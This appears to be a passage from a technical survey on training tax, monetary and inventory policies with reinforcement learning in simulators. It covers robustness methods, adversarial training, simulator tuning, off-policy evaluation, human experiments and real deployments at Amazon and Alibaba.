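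In the tax example, let $S$ be the belief that both elasticities are equally likely. With $\tau = 0.21$, the opponent raises the probability of the higher elasticity from 50% to 75%, and the best tax rate is 59%. The best rate rises towards the 68% that maximises the average as $\tau$ grows, and falls towards the worst-case rate of 50% as $\tau$ shrinks to zero.

The penalty has no natural unit, so Hansen and Sargent set it with *detection-error probabilities*. A modeller proceeds as follows:

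1. Choose a value of $\tau$, then compute the robust policy and the opponent's model.
2. Simulate many data records from each of the two models, as long as the record used to fit the simulator.
3. For each record, pick the model under which the data are more likely. The detection-error probability is the share of records for which this picks the wrong model.
4. If the share is close to 50%, the models are almost impossible to tell apart and the planner can afford to guard against larger errors, so lower $\tau$. If it is close to zero, the real data would probably have exposed the error already, so raise $\tau$.

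Modellers often aim for a detection-error probability of 10% or 20%. If the shocks are independent and normally distributed, and the opponent shifts their mean by $w$ standard deviations, then with $T$ periods of data the probability is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{w\sqrt{T}}{2}\right)$$

An earlier section described an inflation forecast with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points whose centre was off by 0.1 points. With 80 quarters of data, the detection-error probability for this error is 19%, so it is well worth guarding against. For an error of 0.25 points, the probability is about 1%. A bank that aims for a detection-error probability of 10% would guard against errors of up to 0.14 points, or up to 0.29 points with only 20 quarters of data.

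The penalty follows from this. If a bad shock of one standard deviation lowers welfare by one unit, the opponent gains $w$ from a shift of $w$ standard deviations and incurs a penalty of $\tau w^2/2$. It therefore chooses $w = 1/\tau$, which maximizes the difference. For 80 quarters and a probability of 10%, $\tau$ is about 3.5.

This opponent can make its distortions depend on what happened earlier in the economy, so it can imitate some mechanisms that the simulator lacks and that no range of parameters would include. The method still protects only against models close to the fitted one. Levin and Williams made this objection to robust monetary policy in general, and their forward-looking and backward-looking models differ too much for small distortions of one to resemble the other. The data also come from past policy, under which two models may be hard to tell apart even though they predict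 completely different results for a new policy.

### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

Critics say that worst-case planners let one unlikely possibility determine the policy. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the elasticity is 0.25 and a 1% chance that it is 1. The worst-case tax rate is still 50%, which collects 0.419 on average, compared with 0.531 for the 80% rate. The government would give up about a fifth of its expected revenue to protect itself against a 1% risk.

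Leaving such an unlikely economy out of the set is reasonable when the data can rule it out, and Hansen and Sargent's detection-error probabilities are a systematic way to decide. But a small change to the set can have a large effect on the recommended policy. Dropping the higher elasticity, for example, raises the recommended rate from 50% to 80%.

Minimising regret addresses the objection more directly, because it also counts what the government loses by being too careful. In the two-elasticity example, it gives a rate of 64% instead of 50%. But it doesn't use probabilities either (the entropy penalty does), so it would still give 64% if the lower elasticity were 99% likely.

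Guarding against a bad model can also mean intervening more strongly. In the invented epidemic from the pandemic section, a stringency of 0.89 holds the reproduction number at 1 if the response to restrictions matches the fitted estimate. If the response is 10% weaker, the required stringency rises to 0.99, so a planner who prepares for the weaker response imposes stricter closures.

Ordinary training is biased toward optimism, since it selects policies whose scores the simulator inflates. Some pessimism helps to correct this, but the bias does not justify unlimited pessimism. The worst-case criterion makes most sense where one outcome is much worse than the rest and hard to reverse, such as inflation that grows without limit. A tax that raises somewhat too little can be corrected in the next budget, so average revenue or regret is a better criterion there.

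### Training against an adversary

The step-by-step calculation for robust decision processes is impractical in a simulator with thousands of interacting agents. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* approximates the worst case by trial and error. It treats modelling errors as extra forces on the system and trains a second network, the adversary, to apply them as harmfully as it can. In an economic simulator, the adversary might change how fast firms adjust prices or how much households save. The planner learns to raise social welfare while the adversary, whose strength the modeller limits, learns to lower it. This adversary changes the economy around the simulated people, unlike in Zhao and colleagues' tax experiment, where the people were the adversaries.

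The adversary adds a third learner to a system that was already unstable with two. If the limit on the adversary is too loose, the adversary can ruin the economy under every policy, and the planner learns nothing useful.

A policy may also learn to beat one adversary in particular. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* describes a robot that learns to walk while an adversary pushes it like a wind. If the wind always comes from the left, the robot can learn to lean left, and it may fall over when the wind stops because it keeps leaning. The researchers checked for this by testing policies against adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained with a single adversary did much worse against these unfamiliar adversaries than policies trained with three.

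Their remedy is a pool of adversaries, each starting from different random weights. The program picks one at random at the start of every run. Once the policy learns to counter one, another can gain by pushing in a different direction. The table shows average scores on simulated robots with combinations of friction not used in training.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Domain randomisation | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
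|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |
| Hopper | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half Cheetah | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |

The pool made a large difference for one robot, a modest one for another and almost none for the third. Domain randomisation was best for two robots and by far the worst for the other. The researchers gave no error margins for these scores, so small differences mean little. For someone training an economic policy, the swap test is probably more useful than the ranking. It needs only a few extra training runs, and it shows whether the policy has learned to withstand errors in general or only those that one opponent produces.

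Other studies report similar limits. *Probabilistic Perspectives on Error Minimization in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that retraining on an adversary's perturbations protects well against known adversaries but often fails against new ones. Such retraining can also make training unstable and lower the policy's performance. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* criticises existing adversarial methods for requiring the modeller to specify the kind of perturbation in advance, although the modeller typically doesn't know what changes will occur.

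Some newer methods use more than one adversary or more than one model. *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness* (Dong et al., 2025) trains a policy against a distribution of adversaries and maximises a lower quantile of its rewards, such as the level it exceeds in nine runs out of ten. This takes enough extra computation that the paper also offers a simplified version. *Robust Ensemble Adversarial Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, He and Oliehoek, 2022) combines an adversary with an ensemble of learned models. The resulting policies did better than policies trained as if the learned model were correct.

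*Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026) applies the idea to economic conditions in finance. An adversary perturbs macroeconomic indicators, a generative model produces matching market data, and a program learns to trade under those conditions without directly observing what the adversary changed. A single trader can treat the economy as given, but a government's policy changes the economy, so the adversary used to train it has to act on a system that is also responding to the policy.

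### Adversarial training in a macroeconomic simulator

Agrawal and colleagues tested adversarial training on policies for a whole simulated economy, using an agent-based model with households, firms, a central bank and a government. They first trained policies with ordinary reinforcement learning, then changed the model to imitate the difference between a simulator and the real economy. Small changes made the policies noticeably less effective.

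Agrawal and colleagues then tried several types of adversarial training. They report that these made the policies resilient to the shifts used in training and to kinds of shift that the training had not included. The second result matters more, because a government can't list in advance every way in which its simulator is wrong. It is also more surprising, because adversarial training in other fields often fails against new adversaries. The paper won a best-paper award at a 2025 AAAI workshop, but workshop papers usually receive a lighter review than full conference papers.

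The value of protection against unforeseen shifts depends on how much they differ from the shifts in training. In the tax model with hidden income, for example, if the planner trains with an elasticity of 0.25 against an adversary that makes people hide a share $0.4t$ of their income, the best rate is about 71% instead of 80%. If the elasticity is instead 0.6 and no one hides income, an error the planner never trained on, the 71% rate raises 0.338, compared with 0.330 for the 50% baseline and 0.305 for the 80% rate. The planner seems to have learned a general kind of robustness, and its 71% rate loses less than 3% of revenue in the original simulator.

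Training against hiding also protected against a high elasticity because both make high taxes less profitable. If the true elasticity is 0.125, high taxes are more profitable than the simulator predicts, and the training leaves the planner worse off, because the 71% rate raises 0.608 while the 80% rate raises 0.654. A test of unforeseen shifts should therefore include some that favour the original policy and some that harm it.

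All the shifts in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments are variants of one model, so running the adversarially trained policies in a rival model would be a much harder test. Comparing them with policies trained by domain randomisation on the same computing budget would also be useful, since that method is simpler and was the better choice for two of the three robots.

### Cheaper protection

A bonus for acting at random, which many reinforcement-learning algorithms already use, may give some protection against simulator error. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target. With ordinary training, the arm always took the same route, so it nearly always hit an obstacle that they added later. With the bonus, it learned many routes and often got around the obstacle.

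Eysenbach and Levine prove that training a policy with a bonus for randomness maximises a lower bound on worst-case reward over a set of altered environments, and that the set grows as the policy becomes more random. The AI Economist's planner receives such a bonus during training, but the theorem gives it little protection. The theorem applies to a planner trained on a more pessimistic reward, based on the logarithm of the original one. Eysenbach and Levine also found that the bonus must be fairly large. A government would find it hard to defend a tax system that remains partly random after training, and removing the randomness before adoption would remove the source of the protection.

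Restricting the policy to a rule with a few coefficients is more practical. Simple interest-rate rules showed advantages when moved between models, and training such a rule also takes less computation. However, the restriction gives up any welfare a more flexible policy would have gained.

Keeping a policy simple doesn't protect it from errors that affect simple and complicated policies alike. The 80% tax rate is a single number, yet it collects only 64% of the maximum revenue when the elasticity is 1. A modeller can therefore train a simple rule with domain randomisation, much as Levin and Williams tuned simple rules for average performance across several models. This is a sensible first attempt before trying adversarial methods.

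### Tuning the simulator on real results

All of these methods accept the simulator's errors and change the policy. The opposite approach is to change the simulator until the policies trained in it work well in the real world. In Anand, Sawant and colleagues' *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025), the simulator's parameters $\theta$ solve

$$\max_\theta \; W\big(p_\theta, R\big) \quad \text{where} \quad p_\theta = \arg\max_p W(p, S_\theta)$$

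The inner problem is ordinary training in the simulator. The outer problem is to evaluate the simulator by how well the resulting policy performs in the real world, whether or not the simulator fits past data.

The method trains a policy in the simulator, runs it in the real environment, and adjusts $\theta$ in whatever direction would improve the real result. To find that direction, it has to know how the trained policy would change if the simulator changed. Let $g(\phi,\theta)$ be the gradient that training follows, where $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights. Training stops when $g = 0$, and the implicit function theorem then gives

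$$\frac{d\phi}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial \phi}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}$$

so the method does not have to retrain the policy for every possible change to the simulator.

Suppose the real economy has an elasticity of 0.25 and people hide a share $0.4t$ of their income at tax rate $t$, but the simulator leaves out hiding. With the correct elasticity, the simulator produces a tax rate of 80%, which raises 0.364 in the real economy. The learned rate is $1/(1+e)$, where $e$ is the simulated elasticity, so it initially falls by 0.64 percentage points for each increase of 0.01 in $e$. A lower rate would raise more real revenue, so the method increases $e$. It stops at about 0.41, which is the wrong elasticity but leads the simulator to the best tax rate, 71%, and raises real revenue to 0.373.

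Anand and colleagues found the same thing with a simulated quadcopter, a small drone that had to hover at a fixed point. They set its mass in the training simulator to half the true value. Their method adjusted the mass until the policy flew the drone almost as well as possible, but the final mass was still wrong. A modeller who tuned an economic simulator this way therefore could not treat its parameters as facts about people. For example, using the false elasticity of 0.41 to evaluate a new policy of tax audits would lead to bad decisions, because audits reduce hiding and the simulator models all hiding as people working less.

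Their other two examples were a decision problem with three states and a simple linear system. The quadcopter test used a second copy of the simulator as the "real world." None of the three examples involves an economy, and the researchers present them as illustrations rather than evidence of performance.

The main obstacle for a government is that every adjustment requires a real-world result. A country that changed its tax rate once a year would need 30 years for 30 adjustments, and the economy would probably change in the meantime. A government could also use the same results to adjust the tax rate directly, like the earlier baseline that learns from experience. Anand and colleagues argue that tuning the simulator can be easier than tuning a policy network, because a simulator often has only a few uncertain parameters while a network has very many weights. That advantage disappears if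 the policy is a simple rule.

### Finding the errors that a policy would exploit

Christoph Dann, Yishay Mansour and Mehryar Mohri take a different approach in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. They look for the simulator with the smallest worst-case gap over all the policies that someone might train in it:

$$\min_S \max_p \; |W(p,R) - W(p,S)|$$

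It makes sense to choose a simulator for its small gap between simulated and real performance, although choosing a policy that way would be a mistake. A small gap for every policy also limits the regret of the policy that scores highest in the simulator.

Dann and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the largest gap is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with a different reward. A separate network, the critic, estimates how wrong the simulator's next-step prediction is in each situation, and the adversarial policy receives this estimated error as its reward. The policy learns to steer the real system into the situations that the simulator predicts worst. The program records what happens there, adds the data to the training set and refits the simulator.

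They tested this on simulated robots and other control tasks, starting from data with few examples of difficult situations such as collisions. The method reduced prediction error in those situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2 compared with ordinary fitting. For a swinging pendulum, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in difficult situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081. A modeller who compared only the average errors would have chosen the worse simulator for training a policy.

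In a second experiment, the researchers trained new policies entirely in the finished simulators and then ran them in the original environment. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible performance in all four tasks, while those trained in ordinary simulators failed in three. The ordinary simulators had used as much data from the environment, so the difference must come from how the two methods chose and used their data.

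Nobody could collect data on a national economy this way. Each simulator in the second experiment used a million steps of real experience, which would be 250,000 years of quarterly data. The adversarial policy would also have to deliberately put the economy into the conditions whose consequences economists understand least. Like Anand and colleagues, Dann, Mansour and Mohri did not test their method on an economy.

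A more realistic use of policy-aware training would be with a large agent-based model in place of the real world. Such models can be too slow for the millions of steps that reinforcement learning needs, so researchers fit fast approximations to them. The modeller would use policy-aware training to decide where to run the full model next, which would put no one at risk. The policy would then have fewer errors in the approximation to exploit, but the errors in the agent-based model itself would remain.

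## Checking the policy against real people and real outcomes

If every available simulator contains the same error, none of the tests and training methods described so far will reveal it. Finding it requires evidence from outside the simulators, such as records the modeller did not use, experiments with real people, or results from places that have tried the policy. The easiest of these to get is also the least informative about a new policy.

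### Forecasts under the old policy

The usual out-of-sample check is to fit the simulator to part of the historical data and forecast the rest. This can show that a simulator fits only one period, much as Trott and colleagues' pandemic model fitted 2021 worse than 2020. But if the government followed the same policy throughout, a good forecast shows only that the simulator works under that policy.

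Suppose a country has always had a flat tax of 50%. One simulator has an elasticity of 0.25 and assumes people would earn 100 without the tax. Another has an elasticity of 1 and assumes they would earn 168. Both predict revenue of 42 every year, so we can't distinguish them by testing on held-out years at 50%, however many we use. At a tax rate of 80%, the first predicts revenue of 53.5 and the second 26.9.

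The check is more useful if the held-out years follow a reform. If the country had once raised the tax to 55%, the first simulator would have predicted a rise in revenue to 45.0, and the second a fall to 41.6. A recession in the same year could easily hide a difference of that size, so the modeller would want several reforms to test against. Most historical reforms are also much smaller than the change a learned policy would make.

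*Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much less accurate forecasts can become when the policy changes. The researchers, who work at Amazon, wanted to predict how much stock would arrive at warehouses under a new ordering policy covering about 100,000 products. Forecasting models trained on records from earlier policies had errors of about 12% on held-out historical data, but 25% to 28% under the new policy. The same type of model had errors of 9% to 15% when trained on simulations of the new policy instead. In another deployment, the simulations reduced the error by only one to three percentage points.

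### Backtests and off-policy evaluation

A backtest estimates how a new policy would have performed in the past. The historical record only contains the results of the old policy, so a model has to supply the results of the new one. Hinterlang and Tänzer ran a backtest when they compared their learned interest-rate rules with the Federal Reserve's actual decisions, so any errors in their fitted equations carry over into the comparison.

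*Off-policy evaluation* tries to avoid this by reusing real outcomes. It gives more weight to the past decisions that the new policy would also have made. If the old policy $b$ took action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ and earned reward $r_i$, the estimated value of the new policy $p$ over $n$ decisions is

$$\hat W(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(a_i \mid s_i)}{b(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i$$

Suppose a job centre offers training to a random 5% of its clients, and the new policy would offer it to everyone. In the estimate of the new policy's results, each client who got the offer counts 20 times and the rest count for nothing. This estimate is correct on average, but only about 50 of every 1,000 records are useful. If the old policy never offered training, none of the records are useful.

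The problem gets much worse when a policy makes a series of decisions, because the weights multiply. Suppose a learned interest-rate rule would have agreed with the central bank in half of all quarters, with each quarter independent of the others. The chance of agreement throughout a two-year period would then be 1 in 256. Eighty quarters of data contain only ten separate two-year periods, so the bank's decisions probably never matched the rule's throughout any of them.

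Governments also rarely choose actions at random, and if the record omits their reasons, the estimate will be biased even when there is plenty of data. This may be why the policy that Abdollahi and colleagues trained on pandemic records never chose a strict lockdown. Doubly robust methods combine the weights with a model's predictions and use real outcomes to correct those predictions. When nobody has tried an action, there are no outcomes to correct with, so these methods rely on the model's predictions alone.

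### The AI Economist's experiment with people

An experiment can generate data on a new policy without imposing it on a country. For their 2020 paper, Zheng and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The first batch had 58 participants and the second had 57, and the same person could take part in both. Participants played in groups of four, each controlling one agent. They played four rounds in random order, one each with no taxes, the US federal schedule, the Saez schedule and the learned schedule.

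The researchers had to simplify the game for people:

| Feature | Simulated agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Allowed | Removed, because no trading interface was usable enough |
| Effort | Moving, collecting and building all cost labour | Only building costs labour, at 15 units per house instead of 10 |
| Length of a round | 1,000 steps | 3,000 steps in five minutes |
| Income brackets | Original cut-offs | Cut-offs divided by three |

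The screen showed participants how many more houses they could profitably build in the current tax period. They received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their agent's utility, and earned $11.26 on average for about half an hour. Everyone had already practised the game without being told about taxes.

The learned policy normally changes its tax rates every year, but the participants faced a single fixed schedule. Zheng and colleagues called it the "Camelback" because of its shape. It taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins more heavily than the other schedules did. They chose it from several learned policies that had done at least as well as the baselines, and reported that policies with more random behaviour transferred less well. (A bonus for randomness during training, which gave some protection in the robot-arm experiment, may therefore not help here.)

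The researchers did not retrain the policy, but they did recalibrate it by dividing the bracket cut-offs by three. People earned much less than the simulated agents, so hardly anyone would have reached the upper brackets with the original cut-offs. A government could use income statistics to make a similar adjustment, but only after it knew how the new tax had changed incomes.

In the first batch, the Camelback scored about the same as the Saez schedule on equality times productivity. It did significantly better than no taxes, but its lead over the federal schedule was not significant. In the second batch, Zheng and colleagues instead measured the sum of everyone's utility, giving more weight to people who ended with fewer coins. On that measure, the Camelback did significantly better than all three alternatives.

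The 16% lead in simulation came from a learned policy that adjusts its rates every year, and the experiment never tested that policy on people. It tested the Camelback, which was only competitive with the Saez schedule in simulation too, so the tie between them doesn't contradict the 16% lead.

Two statistical choices make the results less certain. The researchers dropped 14 of the 125 rounds because the group produced fewer than 1,000 coins, often after someone lost their connection or stopped playing. A bad tax can also make people stop working, and this rule would remove some of the evidence of this. In the first batch, they also ran the significance test on individual participants, although equality times productivity is one number for a whole group, so four players who share a round don't provide four independent results. The second batch avoided this problem by keeping groups together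 and comparing whole groups.

People behaved differently from the simulated agents. They were less productive, and they improved with practice. Unlike the agents, some also blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the lack of trading partly explains this behaviour, since an agent that can sell to its neighbours has a reason to let them work. Retraining the agents without trading would show how much of the difference was due to the changed rules rather than human nature.

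The experiment is useful evidence that the schedule does not depend on taxpayers calculating perfectly. It can't reveal mechanisms missing from the simulation, because the participants played by nearly the same rules as the agents. Nobody could hide income, move abroad or retire, and the most anyone could gain from responding well to a tax was a few dollars. For a national economy, such an experiment is most useful for screening out weak schedules. A schedule that fails with people in the game it was designed for is a poor candidate for a pilot, but one that succeeds has still not been tested against most features of a real economy.

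### Pilots and what they miss

In a pilot, a government tries the policy on some people or places and compares them with the rest. The results include the effects of any mechanisms the modellers missed, and choosing the people or places at random makes the comparison fair. The comparison can still be wrong if the policy also affects people outside the pilot.

Suppose 1,000 people in a town are looking for work and employers will fill 200 jobs whatever happens. A learned policy gives some job seekers coaching that makes them twice as likely to be hired as those who don't get it.

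| People coached | Chance of a job, coached | Chance of a job, others | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% | 200 |
| 10 | 40% | 20% | 200 |
| 500 | 27% | 13% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 20% | – | 200 |

Every pilot finds that coaching doubles a person's chances of getting a job, but the programme creates no jobs. Spillovers can also make a policy look worse than it is, for example if newly hired people spend their wages locally and create work for others.

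The remedy is to choose whole towns at random to receive the policy, then compare total employment in towns with and without it. A staged introduction does this in waves, using the towns still waiting as the comparison. However, it cannot measure effects that reach every town at once, such as a change in national prices, and no comparison towns remain once the last one joins.

People also know that a pilot will end. As in Lucas's example of the investment tax credit, firms hurry to use a credit they expect to lapse, so a one-year pilot would greatly overstate the effect of a permanent credit.

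A central bank can't run a pilot, because it sets one interest rate for the whole economy. It could instead record a learned rule's recommendations for a few years without following them. This would show how the rule handles preliminary statistics and whether any of its recommendations are absurd, but not what would have happened to inflation if the bank had followed them.

### Field trials in online retail

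Some companies have used simulator-trained policies in their daily business. In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) trained a policy that decides how much of each product Amazon should order. Ordering too little loses sales, and ordering too much ties up money in stock.

Their simulator replays historical data. They assume that demand, prices, costs and delivery times do not depend on how much the company orders, so they can use a recorded week of demand to test any order quantity, including one that nobody tried. The simulator calculates sales as the smaller of demand and stock, and next week's stock as what remains plus deliveries. Off-policy evaluation fails for untried actions because their outcomes are missing from the record, but the simulator can calculate those outcomes.

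Some demand is also missing from the record, because a sold-out product has no sales. Madeka and colleagues estimate this demand from visits to the product's web page. If 1,000 visits led to 50 sales while the product was available, another 400 visits after it sold out would imply 20 lost sales.

They also prove a limit on the error of such a backtest. With $n$ independent products, $|\Theta|$ candidate policies, $T$ periods and rewards between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, the error for every policy at once is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

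$$T\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\Theta|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

when the record is complete. For 80,000 products (the number in their data), a million policies and a probability of 95%, this is about 1% of the range of possible total rewards. Searching through a million policies therefore does little harm. For a single national economy, $n$ is 1 and the limit is about three times the whole range, so it rules out nothing. Real products are not fully independent, since a recession affects most of them at once, but there is still far more information in 80,000 products than in one country.

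In the backtest, the learned policy earned 21% more than a standard ordering rule, based on the scores in the paper's table (the text gives 23%). Madeka and colleagues then randomly assigned 10,000 real products to the learned policy or the existing system for 26 weeks. The learned policy cut inventory by about 12%, with no significant change in revenue.

That is a success, but a much smaller one than the backtest predicted. Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, returned to the same trial and found no significant change in the reward the policy was trained to maximise. In the first simulator, suppliers always delivered every order in full and in one shipment. Real suppliers might send only 75 of the 100 units ordered, or spread the delivery over several weeks. Andaz and colleagues trained a neural network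 to predict deliveries, added it to the simulator and trained a new policy.

| Policy | Gain in the first simulator | Gain in the simulator with realistic deliveries | Gain in real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21% | 10% | Not significant |
| Trained with realistic deliveries | – | 18% | 3.5% and 2.7% |

Adding the missing mechanism to the simulator halved the original policy's predicted gain and led to a new policy that outperformed the existing system in both of its trials. But the real gains were less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Part of the difference would be explained if the existing system was stronger than the simulator's baseline, which it may have been. The new simulator correctly ranked the learned policy above the baseline but did not accurately predict how much better it would perform.

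Wang and colleagues tested the assumption behind the replay method in a year-long randomised deployment. Demand and delivery times differed slightly but significantly between products under the new policy and the rest, while prices and costs did not differ significantly. The assumption is therefore only approximately true, even in a business that suits it well. For individual products in each week, simulated sales closely matched real sales, but real orders were only about 70% as large as simulated ones. Wang and colleagues suspect operational limits changed the orders after the policy chose them, which would be an example of the action gap.

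Customers respond more directly to a search engine, which decides which products they see. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) trained simulated shoppers to imitate customers, using hundreds of millions of records from Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace. Search policies trained on these shoppers raised revenue from real customers by more than 2% compared with a conventional machine-learning method. But the simulator became less accurate as a policy moved away from the one that had produced the records, and a powerful algorithm could easily learn a policy that did well only in the simulator. The researchers therefore limited the size of the policy's actions, giving up some possible improvement to keep the simulator accurate.

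The largest deployment is at Alibaba. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordering policy built around a classic inventory rule, in which the company orders enough to bring its total stock up to a target. The neural network sets the target rather than the order itself. According to Rawat, earlier studies found that reinforcement learning could match strong traditional rules on some inventory problems only after extensive tuning.

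In July 2024, Alibaba tried the policy on 10% of imported products, chosen because they had serious inventory problems. The time their stock spent in the warehouse fell by 9.5 days relative to other imported products. In April 2025, the company extended the policy to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones, and the average improvement was one day for imports and two for domestic products. Products picked at their worst usually recover somewhat anyway, and they have more room to improve, so a government that pilots a policy in its most troubled regions should likewise expect smaller gains when it extends the policy to the rest.

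In April 2025, so few products remained under the old system that Alibaba had to simulate how that system would have performed. It compared the learned policy's real results with these simulated ones, so an error in the simulation could have biased the comparison in favor of either system. By October 2025, the learned policy managed every product that Alibaba itself sold on its Tmall site, covering more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

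These companies had advantages that a finance ministry lacks. They could test policies on thousands of products at random, see results within weeks and reverse a bad decision cheaply. Most importantly, a shopper who wants a kettle still wants one if the warehouse orders 300 instead of 200, whereas taxpayers change their behaviour when the tax rate changes. Their response is the hardest thing to get right in a tax simulator.

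### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

For a proper test, researchers would have to try many policies both in a simulator and in reality, then compare how the policies rank in each. No government could do this with taxes, so the best available evidence comes from robotics.

In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) tested 13 walking policies from two training runs, both in a simulator and on a real humanoid robot. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between simulated and real rankings stayed below 0.25. Rankings from a simulator with an adversary pushing the robot agreed slightly less with the real ones, and training scores correlated negatively with real performance.

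All 13 policies came from late in training, when scores had levelled off, so their simulator scores were almost equal. The simulator might still have distinguished a good policy from a terrible one. For an economic planner, the result is a reason not to choose the highest-scoring policy from several training runs when their scores are close. It is less relevant to a learned policy that scores far higher than the existing one.

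How well the simulated ranking matched the real one also depended on the score. A second test ran five walking policies over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The two rankings matched perfectly on a score that combined several aspects of walking, but their correlation was −0.3 on a score for stability alone. With five policies, a perfect match would happen by chance 1 time in 120, while a correlation of −0.3 could easily be chance. An economic simulator might rank policies well by output and badly by equality, so a tester should check each part of the welfare measure separately.

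Khor and Weng propose ranking policies by a pessimistic estimate, which gives more weight to the situations where a policy scored badly in the simulator. This raised the correlation for the 13 policies to 0.55 at the degree of pessimism that worked best, but they could identify that degree only because they already had the real results. They also offer a proof that the pessimistic ranking is always at least as reliable, but it compares upper limits on the errors instead of the errors themselves, so it does not establish the claim.

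### Adoption by governments and central banks

Zheng and colleagues, Trott and colleagues, and Hinterlang and Tänzer all published results from simulations, and none reports that a government or central bank adopted the policy. The deployments at Amazon, Taobao and Alibaba involve inventory and search results, which a company can change without parliamentary approval.

A public institution could still have been using such a policy by October 2026 without disclosing it. A central bank, for example, could consult a learned interest-rate rule as one input among many. But these studies do not provide the evidence needed to claim that a learned tax or interest-rate policy has worked in a real economy.
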